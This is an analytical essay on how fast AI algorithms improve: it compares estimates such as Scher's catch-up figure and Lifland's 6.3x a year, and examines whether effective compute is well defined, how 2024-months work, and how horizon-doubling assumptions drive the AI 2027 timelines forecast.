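The highest well-known estimate is in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Frontier progress is how far improved methods advance the best AI systems for a given growth in compute.

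Scher measured catch-up using models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores from 5 to 65, he drew a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by 16x a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores he trusts more falls by 57x a year, which is where the "60×" in the title comes from. His overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

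The 57x average is fragile. At a score of 45, the compute requirement apparently fell by 30,000x a year, but that figure is based on six models released within seven months. Excluding that score, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the average to 25x. The method also uses the model with the least compute at each score, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. According to Scher, a few such errors pushed an early version of the result to about 200x.

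A commenter objected that the results were driven by two models that were inefficient for their time, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44x and 16x. The commenter withdrew that claim but still thought the method's results were too scattered to support a precise number. Their own forecasts weren't far apart. The commenter guessed that matching a particular DeepSeek model would become about 13x cheaper over the following year, and Scher guessed 20x.

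Catch-up progress of 10x or 20x a year therefore seems believable. But much of it would not help anyone build a model better than the current best, which is the more serious problem for forecasters.

The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. This saves compute for anyone who wants those capabilities, but the larger model has to be trained first, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train it.

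Scher argues that excluding distilled models is unprincipled, since future developers will have existing models to learn from. This is true for developers who are catching up, but not for those at the frontier, who have no better model to copy.

For any training budget, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of data. Developers with many users often overtrain, choosing a smaller model and training it for longer than this balance suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining inflates estimates that infer training compute from prices, but not estimates that count FLOP, since those include the extra training compute.

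Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a median of 40x a year. If price were proportional to the number of parameters, and every model had the compute-optimal balance of parameters and training tokens, tokens would rise in step with parameters and training compute would rise with the square of the parameter count. A 40x fall in price would then mean a 40 × 40 = 1,600x fall in training compute. Lifland did this calculation in 2025 but dismissed the result, blaming distillation, overtraining and models fitted to the benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) treats prices more carefully. It uses only openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on profit margins, and adjusts for falling hardware prices, which leaves a price decline of about 3x a year.

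Fitting to benchmarks makes newer models look better than they are, because developers can only tune a model for tests that exist when they train it. In the *Rosetta Stone* study, Ho and colleagues compared models' results on benchmarks that AI companies advertise with their results on benchmarks that companies don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmark fitting is probably a modest part of the problem, at least for the well-known models in that study.

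A fourth distortion comes from models that reason at length before answering. Scher checked his result against two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer model, which came out seven and a half months after the older one, beat it with about an eleventh of the training compute, a rate of more than 40x a year. But it also generated about seven times as much text to answer the same benchmark questions, so some of the compute saved in training was used to run the model instead.

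Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the choice of models, and Mertens and colleagues' dataset can yield either the standard figure or MIRI's. They estimated shared progress at about 3.5x a year. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro shrank 50-fold between January 2023 and early 2025, or at least 6x a year. When they included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold, or at least 60x a year.

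They also conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which would leave little for algorithms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best early model in their sample is Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already out and had used far more compute. Training compute for the top model therefore appears to grow nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, compared with roughly 25-fold on the usual trend. With that much growth in compute, the regression attributes little of the improvement to better algorithms.

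Catch-up progress matters to a government that restricts training runs above some number of FLOP, because it determines how soon a dangerous model can be trained below that threshold. A timeline forecast needs the rate of progress at the frontier.

### Converting gains from post-training

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, so it misses the gains from post-training, where much recent progress has come from.

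To express such a gain in compute, a researcher first measures a model's score with and without the new technique. The researcher then looks at how score rises with compute among models that lack the technique, and works out how many times as much training compute would have given the same improvement. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. The procedure works for any innovation. The 2024 study used a version of it on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and estimated its gain at 7.2x (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x), or nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

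Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 shows how the calculation works for post-training. They score 2.09 and 2.65 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, a gap of 0.56. With k at 0.168, closing that gap by scaling alone would take e^(0.56/0.168) ≈ 28 times as much compute. Since OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the improvement in methods was equivalent to at least a 28-fold increase in compute. The highest and lowest Llama values for k give 16x and 106x, respectively.

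OpenAI released the two models about six months apart, but the 28x gain reflects more than six months of progress, because OpenAI had not fully applied its 2024 reasoning methods to GPT-4.5. Any one-off gain is similarly hard to convert to an annual rate, because the rate depends on how often such gains occur. A 10x innovation adds 10x a year if an equally good one arrives every year, but only 2.2x a year if the next one takes three years.

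Gains from separate techniques may not multiply. If two techniques fix the same weakness, a developer who already uses one gains little from adding the other. The measured gain also depends on the benchmark, since teaching a model to reason helps far more in mathematics than in recalling facts.

Existing estimates of gains from post-training are correspondingly rough. Epoch AI lists a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues that put the gain from most individual techniques at 5x to 30x, an estimate of roughly 10x for early reasoning models on science and mathematics questions, and an informal estimate of 3x a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

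OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. From this comparison and how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Epoch AI estimates that pre-training and post-training algorithms together improved 2x to 5x a year.

### How Lifland arrived at 6.3x

Lifland needed a single rate of algorithmic progress when he revised the AI 2027 timelines forecast in May 2025. The *Rosetta Stone* and MIRI estimates did not exist yet, so he used the estimates available and arrived at about 6.3x a year for the frontier.

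He found that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by roughly 2.5x to 3.5x a year on text prediction and general-knowledge tests, and by more than 10x a year on mathematics and coding. For example, he compared GPT-4 (March 2023, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) with DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024, 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Compute fell by about 2.8x a year between the two, which is a lower bound on the rate of improvement because DeepSeek-V3 is the better model.

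He compared successive generations of Qwen models at fixed compute. One pair showed a compute-equivalent gain of almost 4x in seven months, while two others showed little improvement over three months. He estimated a gain of about 4x a year, with high uncertainty. He also had an estimate of about 10x a year for combined post-training techniques, but he took it "very lightly".

He combined all this into an estimate of 4x without using a formula. He gave most weight to general ability and a little to mathematics and coding, although the forecast was about an AI that writes code. A forecaster who cared only about coding could have used the same evidence to defend 10x.

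Lifland then raised the 4x to 6.3x, because some innovations are worth more in larger training runs and the comparisons above would miss this. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment makes progress a third faster, increasing it from 0.60 to 0.80 OOMs a year. He was "highly uncertain" about the size of the adjustment, and the evidence for it was thin. One of his sources was a footnote in the 2024 study, where the transformer's gain rises only from 6.6x to 7.2x when training compute grows a thousandfold.

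With training compute growing at 4.5x a year, or 0.65 OOMs, algorithms account for 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.65), or 55%, of the total growth in effective compute. Anson Ho and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had each told him informally that the share was about half, which implies algorithmic progress of about 4.5x a year. This was some reassurance, though all three were looking at much the same evidence.

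The effect of these judgements on the total is smaller than the yearly factors suggest.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | OOMs a year | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 13.5x | 1.13 | 42% |
| 4x | 18x | 1.26 | 48% |
| 6.3x | 28x | 1.45 | 55% |
| 10x | 45x | 1.65 | 60% |
| 20x | 90x | 1.95 | 67% |

The adjustment for scale speeds up total progress by about 16%. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x speeds up total progress by 46%, so a milestone ten years away at the lower rate would be just under seven years away at the higher rate.

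The *Rosetta Stone* figures support Lifland's split. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods contributed about 0.30 of that. With k at 0.168, the remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing 4.5x a year. Lifland gives the same figure, but k is so uncertain that the exact match must be luck.

### Estimates from 2026, and whether the rate has changed

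Estimates from 2026 still differ. In February, Ho put progress at 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and said his answer might vary from day to day. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used older results for its baseline: the compute needed halving every 8.4 months for language models and every 9 months for image classifiers, and progress of about 3x a year based on the prices of open models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of 6x but assumes that total effective compute grows only about 10x a year. It also says training compute grows 4x a year, which leaves about 2.5x for algorithms.

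Many estimates land near 3x or 4x. Some writers find this reassuring, but the agreement is weak evidence for any one estimate, because they could all be right about different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them. The 2024 study covers text prediction up to 2023, the figure of about 4x from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an insider's guess, and the 3x from prices concerns the cost of running models.

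Ho is also suspicious of the 10x-a-year rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks most of the improvement came from better training data, including text generated by other models, and some from innovations that help more at larger scale. If so, "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for the improvement, though A includes better data anyway.

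A might also wrongly include gains from software that runs the same operations faster, which belong under utilisation. This error seems to be small, at least recently. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Nearly all the speedup between 2024 and 2026 came from needing fewer operations. Everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

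Each of these yearly rates is an average over its period, so none shows whether progress has been steady. In May 2025, Lifland thought the efficiency trends looked fairly straight. The *Rosetta Stone* study gives some reason to doubt this. When Ho and colleagues let the capability trend for the best models change slope once, the change fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 units a year after.

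If k stayed at 0.168, effective compute grew by about 8x a year (0.9 OOMs) before the break and 60x a year (1.8 OOMs) after it. A different constant k would change these figures but not the near-doubling in OOMs per year. Training compute did not grow faster in 2024, so the whole increase in the growth rate would have to come from better methods. If training compute grew at a steady 4.5x a year, algorithmic progress would have gone from under 2x a year to about 13x.

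The break may not be real. The data in the main analysis start in 2023, so the slope before the break is based on little more than a year of data. In simulations without any acceleration, the same method still detected one 38% of the time on average. The later models also include the first reasoning models, which use more compute per question and do especially well on the mathematics and reasoning benchmarks common in the sample. Still, METR's time horizons show a similar change at about the same time, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

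## Is effective compute a single well-defined quantity?

The growth rate of A is meaningful only if A has a single value on any given date, as the formula E = C × A assumes. This means an improvement in method must be worth the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one, and the same factor for writing code as for recalling facts. The formula also assumes that separate improvements multiply, since A combines them all.

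If new methods also change k, the slope relating capability to the logarithm of training compute, then A depends on the size of the run. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in the *Rosetta Stone* study that the yearly saving in compute might be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they assumed it was the same because they didn't have enough data to check.

### Rebuilding the gains since 2012

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

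Most of the gains were small. Moving a step that rescales the numbers inside the network improved efficiency by 1.87x, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters by 1.67x, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44x. The gains also did not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements together, the expected loss in efficiency based on the individual results was 3.55x, but the actual loss was 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping single parts overstates what each one contributed.

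This is a problem for anyone who calculates A by multiplying growth factors. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies growth of over 10x a year in effective compute from pre-training by 3x for post-training to get more than 30x.

The transformer's main predecessor was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. At this small scale, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Adding published estimates for improvements not tested in the experiments brought the total efficiency gain to about 76x, whereas the 2024 study of language models had implied 22,000x.

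Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Once they subtracted the floor L₀, the rest of the loss followed a power law:

**L − L₀ = a × C^(−α)**

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the remaining loss by about 19% for either transformer but only 14% for the LSTM. The modern transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, from 7.9x at a remaining loss of 3.4 to 29x at 2.5, and would reach about 77x if the lines continue to the largest training runs of 2017.

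They found one other improvement that depends on scale, this time by calculation. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that the two should grow about equally. The earlier advice wasted little compute at the scales where the OpenAI researchers had tested it, but more as training runs grew.

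Extending these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, gives the following reconstruction.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The reconstructed total is 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8x a year for the earlier estimate. It accounts for about 3.5 of the earlier estimate's 4.3 orders of magnitude. Two changes whose value depends on scale make up 88% of the reconstructed total.

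### How far to trust the reconstruction

The experiments used models far smaller than the ones they are meant to explain. At the 40 tokens per parameter that Gundlach and colleagues used, training a model with 29 million parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Fitted lines from these experiments have to be extended by nearly five orders of magnitude to reach 2023, and the dependence on scale might itself change over that range. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who largely accepts that scale matters, raised this objection to the paper's first version.

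The total is very sensitive to the exponents. Changing the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the lines fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, would put the total gain anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The total has also changed between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930x for the same period, about twice the current figure. The share that depends on scale stayed close to 90%, so I would put much more weight on it than on the total.

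Even the share depends on how well the LSTM was tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and their reconstruction stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in an August 2026 reply, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, that the paper understates its case. The reply focuses on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treated this design as a constant 2x gain. Forethought cites estimates of 7x at 10²² FLOP from one paper and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP from another, with the gain growing with compute in both. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic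 progress in AI* gives lower figures of 3x for models that use an eighth of their parameters and 6x for those that use a thirty-second. The commenter adds that these models need correspondingly more data for each parameter in use, so comparisons that hold data fixed will miss much of the benefit.

Ho's strongest objection is that models became more capable in 2025 without much growth in training compute. A method that helps more at larger scale can't explain progress at the same scale, but better data could.

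Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two causes by comparing model designs and datasets from 2019 with newer ones. They found that most of the progress came from data, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Better data doesn't necessarily multiply compute by a constant factor either. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering training data helps small runs but harms sufficiently large ones. For that technique, A would fall from above 1 to below 1 as runs get larger.

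### Measuring progress against different baselines

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method a researcher uses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers in which only the training compute increases each year. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the paper assumes a constant 2x gain over those at every scale.

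Both measurements are correct. As the target rises, an LSTM needs an ever larger multiple of each new model's compute to match it, while an ordinary transformer always needs twice the new model's compute.

This also suggests that the reference date for effective compute matters. Moving the date multiplies every value of E by the same number only if gains are the same at every scale. In this example, training compute grows 4.1x a year, and effective compute grows 4.1x a year when measured in terms of ordinary transformers but about 6.7x when measured in terms of LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is about a third faster, although the models are the same.

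*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a thought experiment to show how this could mislead a historian of AI. Suppose everyone switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger transformers until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as the runs got larger, the historian could record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though nobody had improved the algorithms during that time.

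A researcher could avoid this error by comparing models that exist. In that imaginary history, a transformer from 2025 would need as much compute as one from 2018 to reach the same score, so the measured progress would correctly be zero. The error comes from estimating how older methods would have performed at compute levels where nobody tried them, or from fitting one slope to designs that scale differently. Statistical studies of long periods fit one slope in this way, so part of the progress over time that they report may be a by-product of growing compute.

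If training runs had stayed the same size, progress would have fallen by about half on a log scale, not by 88%, because a scale-dependent method can still be much better at a fixed size. Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought compares a gain of 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did (3.5x a year) to a gain of 155x with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP (1.9x a year).

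Most of the 155x, though, came from the switch to transformers. Two big changes in eleven years aren't enough to establish a steady rate, and nobody knows when the next one will come.

A real model also provides a rough check at a fixed level of performance. Nanochat, a recent public project, matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with the $43,000 or so that OpenAI spent in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving consists of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuning and 8x from better data. On those guesses, algorithms and data together improved 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7x a year, at the scale of GPT-2.

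### Why C and A don't grow independently

A simple example shows how growth in compute can raise A without any new ideas. Suppose a new method's advantage over the old one is

**A = (C/C₀)^0.2**

where C₀ is the training compute at which the two are equally good. At 100 times C₀ the new method is worth 100^0.2, or about 2.5x, and at 10,000 times C₀ it is worth 6.3x. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, A rises by 4.5^0.2, or about 1.35x a year, even if every researcher goes on holiday. Effective compute grows by 4.5 × 1.35, or about 6.1x.

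The exponent of 0.2 is fairly modest. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39.

In orders of magnitude a year, let c be the growth of training compute, n the gain from new ideas and θ the exponent. Then effective compute grows at

**c + (n + θc) = (1 + θ)c + n**

A researcher would measure the terms in brackets as algorithmic progress. These terms include c, so a forecaster can't change the growth of compute without also changing measured algorithmic progress.

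Suppose training compute grows 4.5x a year and measured algorithmic progress is 3x a year, so effective compute grows by 1.13 OOMs a year. Now suppose growth in training compute slows to about 2.1x a year, half its earlier rate on a logarithmic scale, while researchers keep producing new ideas at the same pace.

| Exponent θ | Growth from new ideas (OOMs a year) | Total growth after the slowdown (OOMs a year) |
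|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 0.73 | 0 | 0.57 |

A forecaster who treats the two rates as independent will predict 0.80 in every case. If all measured algorithmic progress came from growing compute, that prediction would be about 40% too high.

New ideas probably depend on compute as well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A method that outperforms others only in large runs will look unremarkable to anyone who can run only small ones. So n would also fall if compute grew more slowly, perhaps after a delay. Algorithmic progress also affects C, because it changes the best length for a training run.

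Accounting choices can further blur the line between compute and algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that reaches 60% utilisation, drops to 40% after buying more chips because they are harder to coordinate, and then returns to 60% through clever engineering. The company might reasonably call this recovery a 1.5x improvement in its algorithms. But an outsider who assumes 60% utilisation throughout has already counted the gain as compute, and will count it twice if they add the company's figure.

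### Different tasks give different values

Even at one scale, A varies from task to task. At Lifland's rates of about 3x a year for general ability and at least 10x a year for mathematics and coding, A would grow about 27x and at least 1,000x, respectively, over three years. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of that period would have an effective compute of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP for general ability and at least 10²⁹ FLOP for mathematics and coding.

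One response is that abilities tend to rise together, so a single index can summarise them. Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* study provides some support. Its capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons for models held back from the fit. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. This is a good result for a single index, but newer models do better on almost everything, which makes any two measures of progress look closely related.

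The exceptions matter for AI 2027 because its milestone is about coding. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and lower than expected on a test that involves interpreting images. A company that concentrates on code can therefore reach a coding milestone sooner than one would predict from an index of general ability.

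### When the product is still useful

These problems have a limited effect on many forecasts. If a method's advantage grows as C^0.2, where C is training compute, a tenfold difference in compute changes that advantage by a factor of 1.6. By comparison, the choice of Llama family alone moves the *Rosetta Stone* estimate from 4x to 20x a year. Scale dependence is therefore not the main source of error when comparing frontier models a year or two apart.

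A forecaster can also get the right date from an odd baseline by using it consistently. Suppose a milestone needs 100 times as much compute with current transformers, or 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and training compute grows 4.1x a year, or 0.61 OOMs. With no new ideas, the milestone is 2 / 0.61 ≈ 3.3 years away. Measured against LSTMs, the paper's 63% a year makes growth in OOMs about a third faster, but the milestone is also about a third further away, so it still takes 3.3 years to reach.

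The forecast goes wrong if the distance and the growth rate come from different baselines. Dividing the 2 OOMs by the LSTM-based rate of 0.82 gives 2.4 years, which is about ten months too short. This mistake would be easy to make because studies that begin in 2012 include the switch from LSTMs, while forecasters usually judge the distance to a milestone from the models they know.

The product is least reliable over long spans. Training compute grew more than 3,000-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, so an advantage that grows as C^0.2 would have increased fivefold. A backcast that subtracts a constant rate of algorithmic progress over those years assumes that compute growth contributed the same amount to that progress every year.

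## What does it mean to count effective compute in months, and how does that give a date?

A forecaster who measures the distance to a milestone in OOMs has to choose a growth rate for A, and published estimates range from 3x to 60x a year. Measuring the distance in months postpones that choice. The forecaster estimates how long developers would take to reach the milestone at the pace of some recent year, without having to say how much effective compute that pace represents.

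### The 2024-month

Lifland and Jurkovic chose 2024 as the reference year for the AI 2027 timelines forecast. A 2024-month is the amount of AI progress that developers make in one calendar month at the 2024 rate. The forecast attributes half of that progress to compute and half to algorithms, and adds the two. The logarithms of C and A add in the same way, so a 2024-month is a fixed step in log effective compute:

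**one 2024-month = (log₁₀ g_C + log₁₀ g_A) / 12 OOMs**

Here g_C and g_A are the factors by which training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow in a year at the 2024 rate.

The growth rates come from Lifland's notes of the following month, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware progress* (2025). If training compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithms contribute an equal share, effective compute grows by 1.31 OOMs a year, about 0.65 from each. A 2024-month is then 0.109 OOMs, or growth of about 28%. With his revised figure of 6.3x a year for algorithms, it is 0.121 OOMs, or about 32%.

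| Algorithmic progress per year | OOMs in one 2024-month | OOMs in 60 2024-months |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.094 | 5.7 |
| 4.5x | 0.109 | 6.5 |
| 6.3x | 0.121 | 7.3 |
| 10x | 0.138 | 8.3 |

The distance in the bottom row is 2.6 OOMs longer than in the top row, a factor of about 400 in effective compute. But at the 2024 rate developers cover either distance in 60 calendar months, because faster algorithmic progress increases the distance and the speed by the same proportion. The unit's main attraction is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about A and still get the right date, provided that the rate stays where it was in 2024.

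Counting in months also makes expert judgement easier to use. People who work with AI models have some sense of how much the models improve in six months, but hardly anyone has a sense of how much an order of magnitude of effective compute improves them. Forecasters can ask several of these people how many months separate two levels of ability and combine the answers. They can also use any trend measured against the calendar, such as a doubling time or a fall in prices, without first converting it to compute.

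The drawback is that a count of months doesn't show the rate of progress in the reference year, and 2024 was an awkward year to choose. If the break that the *Rosetta Stone* study found in April 2024 is real, a month of progress was worth 0.075 OOMs early in the year and 0.15 OOMs later. Sixty months would be 4.5 OOMs at the earlier rate and 8.9 at the later one. Two experts could both answer "six months" while one of them has in mind twice as much progress as the other.

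The 2024 rate also includes some help from AI. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants from 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. If a model measures the later speedup from AI relative to a world with no AI, then multiplies the 2024 rate by that speedup, it counts the 2024 help twice. If AI sped up algorithmic progress by 5% in 2024, this double counting overstates later algorithmic progress by 5%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

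The months in the forecast's task lengths are a separate matter: a "one-month task" takes a person about 160 hours of work.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two AI 2027 methods starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, and asks how many times it has to double to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. Each doubling takes some number of 2024-months. If that number is the same for every doubling, the distance is

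**distance = t × log₂(H / H₀)**

where H₀ is the starting horizon, H the required one, and t the number of 2024-months per doubling.

Lifland's median for H was ten years of work. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. Growing that much takes 16.3 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic set t at 4.5 months, so the distance in 2024-months is 16.3 × 4.5 = 73.

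Both inputs are very uncertain. Lifland thought an AI that could reliably do six-month projects inside an AI company would be enough. He raised the requirement to ten years because METR's test tasks have clearer goals and feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were competent but often new to the code in question. (On issues from METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.) His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic put the requirement at 1.5 months. He pointed out that METR's human testers score a horizon of about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat people at many coding tasks long before its measured horizon reaches years.

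The doubling time is a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and a figure of 2.5 months on a separate benchmark of software problems. Horizons doubled about every 3.5 months at the 2024 rate, but Lifland and Jurkovic used a slower figure because the 3.5 months came from few models and they wanted a rate that would hold over the long run. The distance to a ten-year horizon, in 2024-months, is 57 with a doubling time of 3.5 months and 114 with 7 months.

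### Does each doubling get easier?

The forecast gives substantial weight to the possibility that horizon doublings become easier as horizons lengthen. AI Futures Project's later model describes this with a doubling difficulty growth factor, d, which is the effective compute (in orders of magnitude) required for one doubling divided by the amount required for the previous one. The horizon grows exponentially in log effective compute if d is 1, superexponentially if d is below 1, and subexponentially if d is above 1. Lifland and Jurkovic used values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1.

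With d at 0.9, the first doubling takes 4.5 2024-months, the next 4.05, the next 3.65, and so on. The total for n doublings is

**t × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)**

For 16.3 doublings this comes to 45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3), or about 37 2024-months, half the exponential figure.

| Required horizon | Doublings | d = 0.9 | d = 1 | d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Lifland's lower bound) | 9.4 | 28 | 42 | 65 |
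| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 29 | 45 | 71 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland's upper bound) | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

*The three right-hand columns are in 2024-months.*

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total cannot exceed t / (1 − d), which here is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 2024-months. At that point the horizon is infinite. In this branch of the model, about 5 OOMs of effective compute beyond early 2025 would produce an AI that can handle coding tasks of any length.

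Because the limit depends only on t and d, the required horizon barely matters. Lifland's median requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, but with d at 0.9 this adds only about eight 2024-months. The starting horizon barely matters either. If the best AI of early 2025 had had a horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes, the milestone would be 44 2024-months further away in the exponential case but only five in the superexponential case.

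That looks wrong, but Lifland replies that nobody should change the starting horizon while holding everything else fixed. He thinks the arguments for superexponential growth get stronger as horizons lengthen, so a forecaster who starts with a much weaker AI should also think it less likely that doublings are already getting easier. This defence is reasonable, but it means that much of the support the forecast might seem to get from the data on horizons has to come from the forecaster's views about d.

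One argument for expecting d to be below 1, which Lifland makes at length on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, is that an AI better than people at essentially every coding task, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at a finite point on the axis, which an exponential curve never does. Lifland also has the intuition that an AI has to learn many separate skills to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but needs to learn little more to go from hundred-year to five-hundred-year tasks, because it already knows how to plan, notice its mistakes and change course.

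There are several objections to this. Lifland and Jurkovic concede in a footnote that the infinite horizon may never arrive, because METR measures whether an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. If the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for METR's human testers, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that outperforms every person. Longer tasks might also get harder to learn if developers have to train on large numbers of them, which would push d above 1. Lifland said on AXRP that he would expect an AI's success rate to fall less steeply with task length as its long-term planning improves, but that this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

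The fall in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 doesn't settle the question, because d describes growth relative to effective compute, while METR measures doubling times in calendar time. If effective compute grew faster from 2024, horizons would double faster even if d were exactly 1. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, leans towards an explanation of this sort in the AI Futures Project post on the later model. He notes that progress on other benchmarks sped up too, including ones where nobody expects superexponential growth, and that companies began scaling up reinforcement learning at about that time.

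Even someone who accepts the argument from infinity has little reason to assume that d is 0.9 from the first doubling. The argument implies that the curve bends somewhere, and where it bends makes a large difference. Suppose d is 1 until the horizon reaches one month, and 0.9 from then on. The first 9.4 doublings take 42 2024-months and the remaining 6.9 take 23, for a total of 65, only eight fewer than in the purely exponential case. Nearly four fifths of the saving in the 37-month figure comes from assuming that doublings start getting easier at once.

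Lifland recalled on AXRP that he set d to 0.9 because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and the April 2025 model allowed no uncertainty about that value. For a ten-year horizon, raising d from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the number of 2024-months from 51 to 68.

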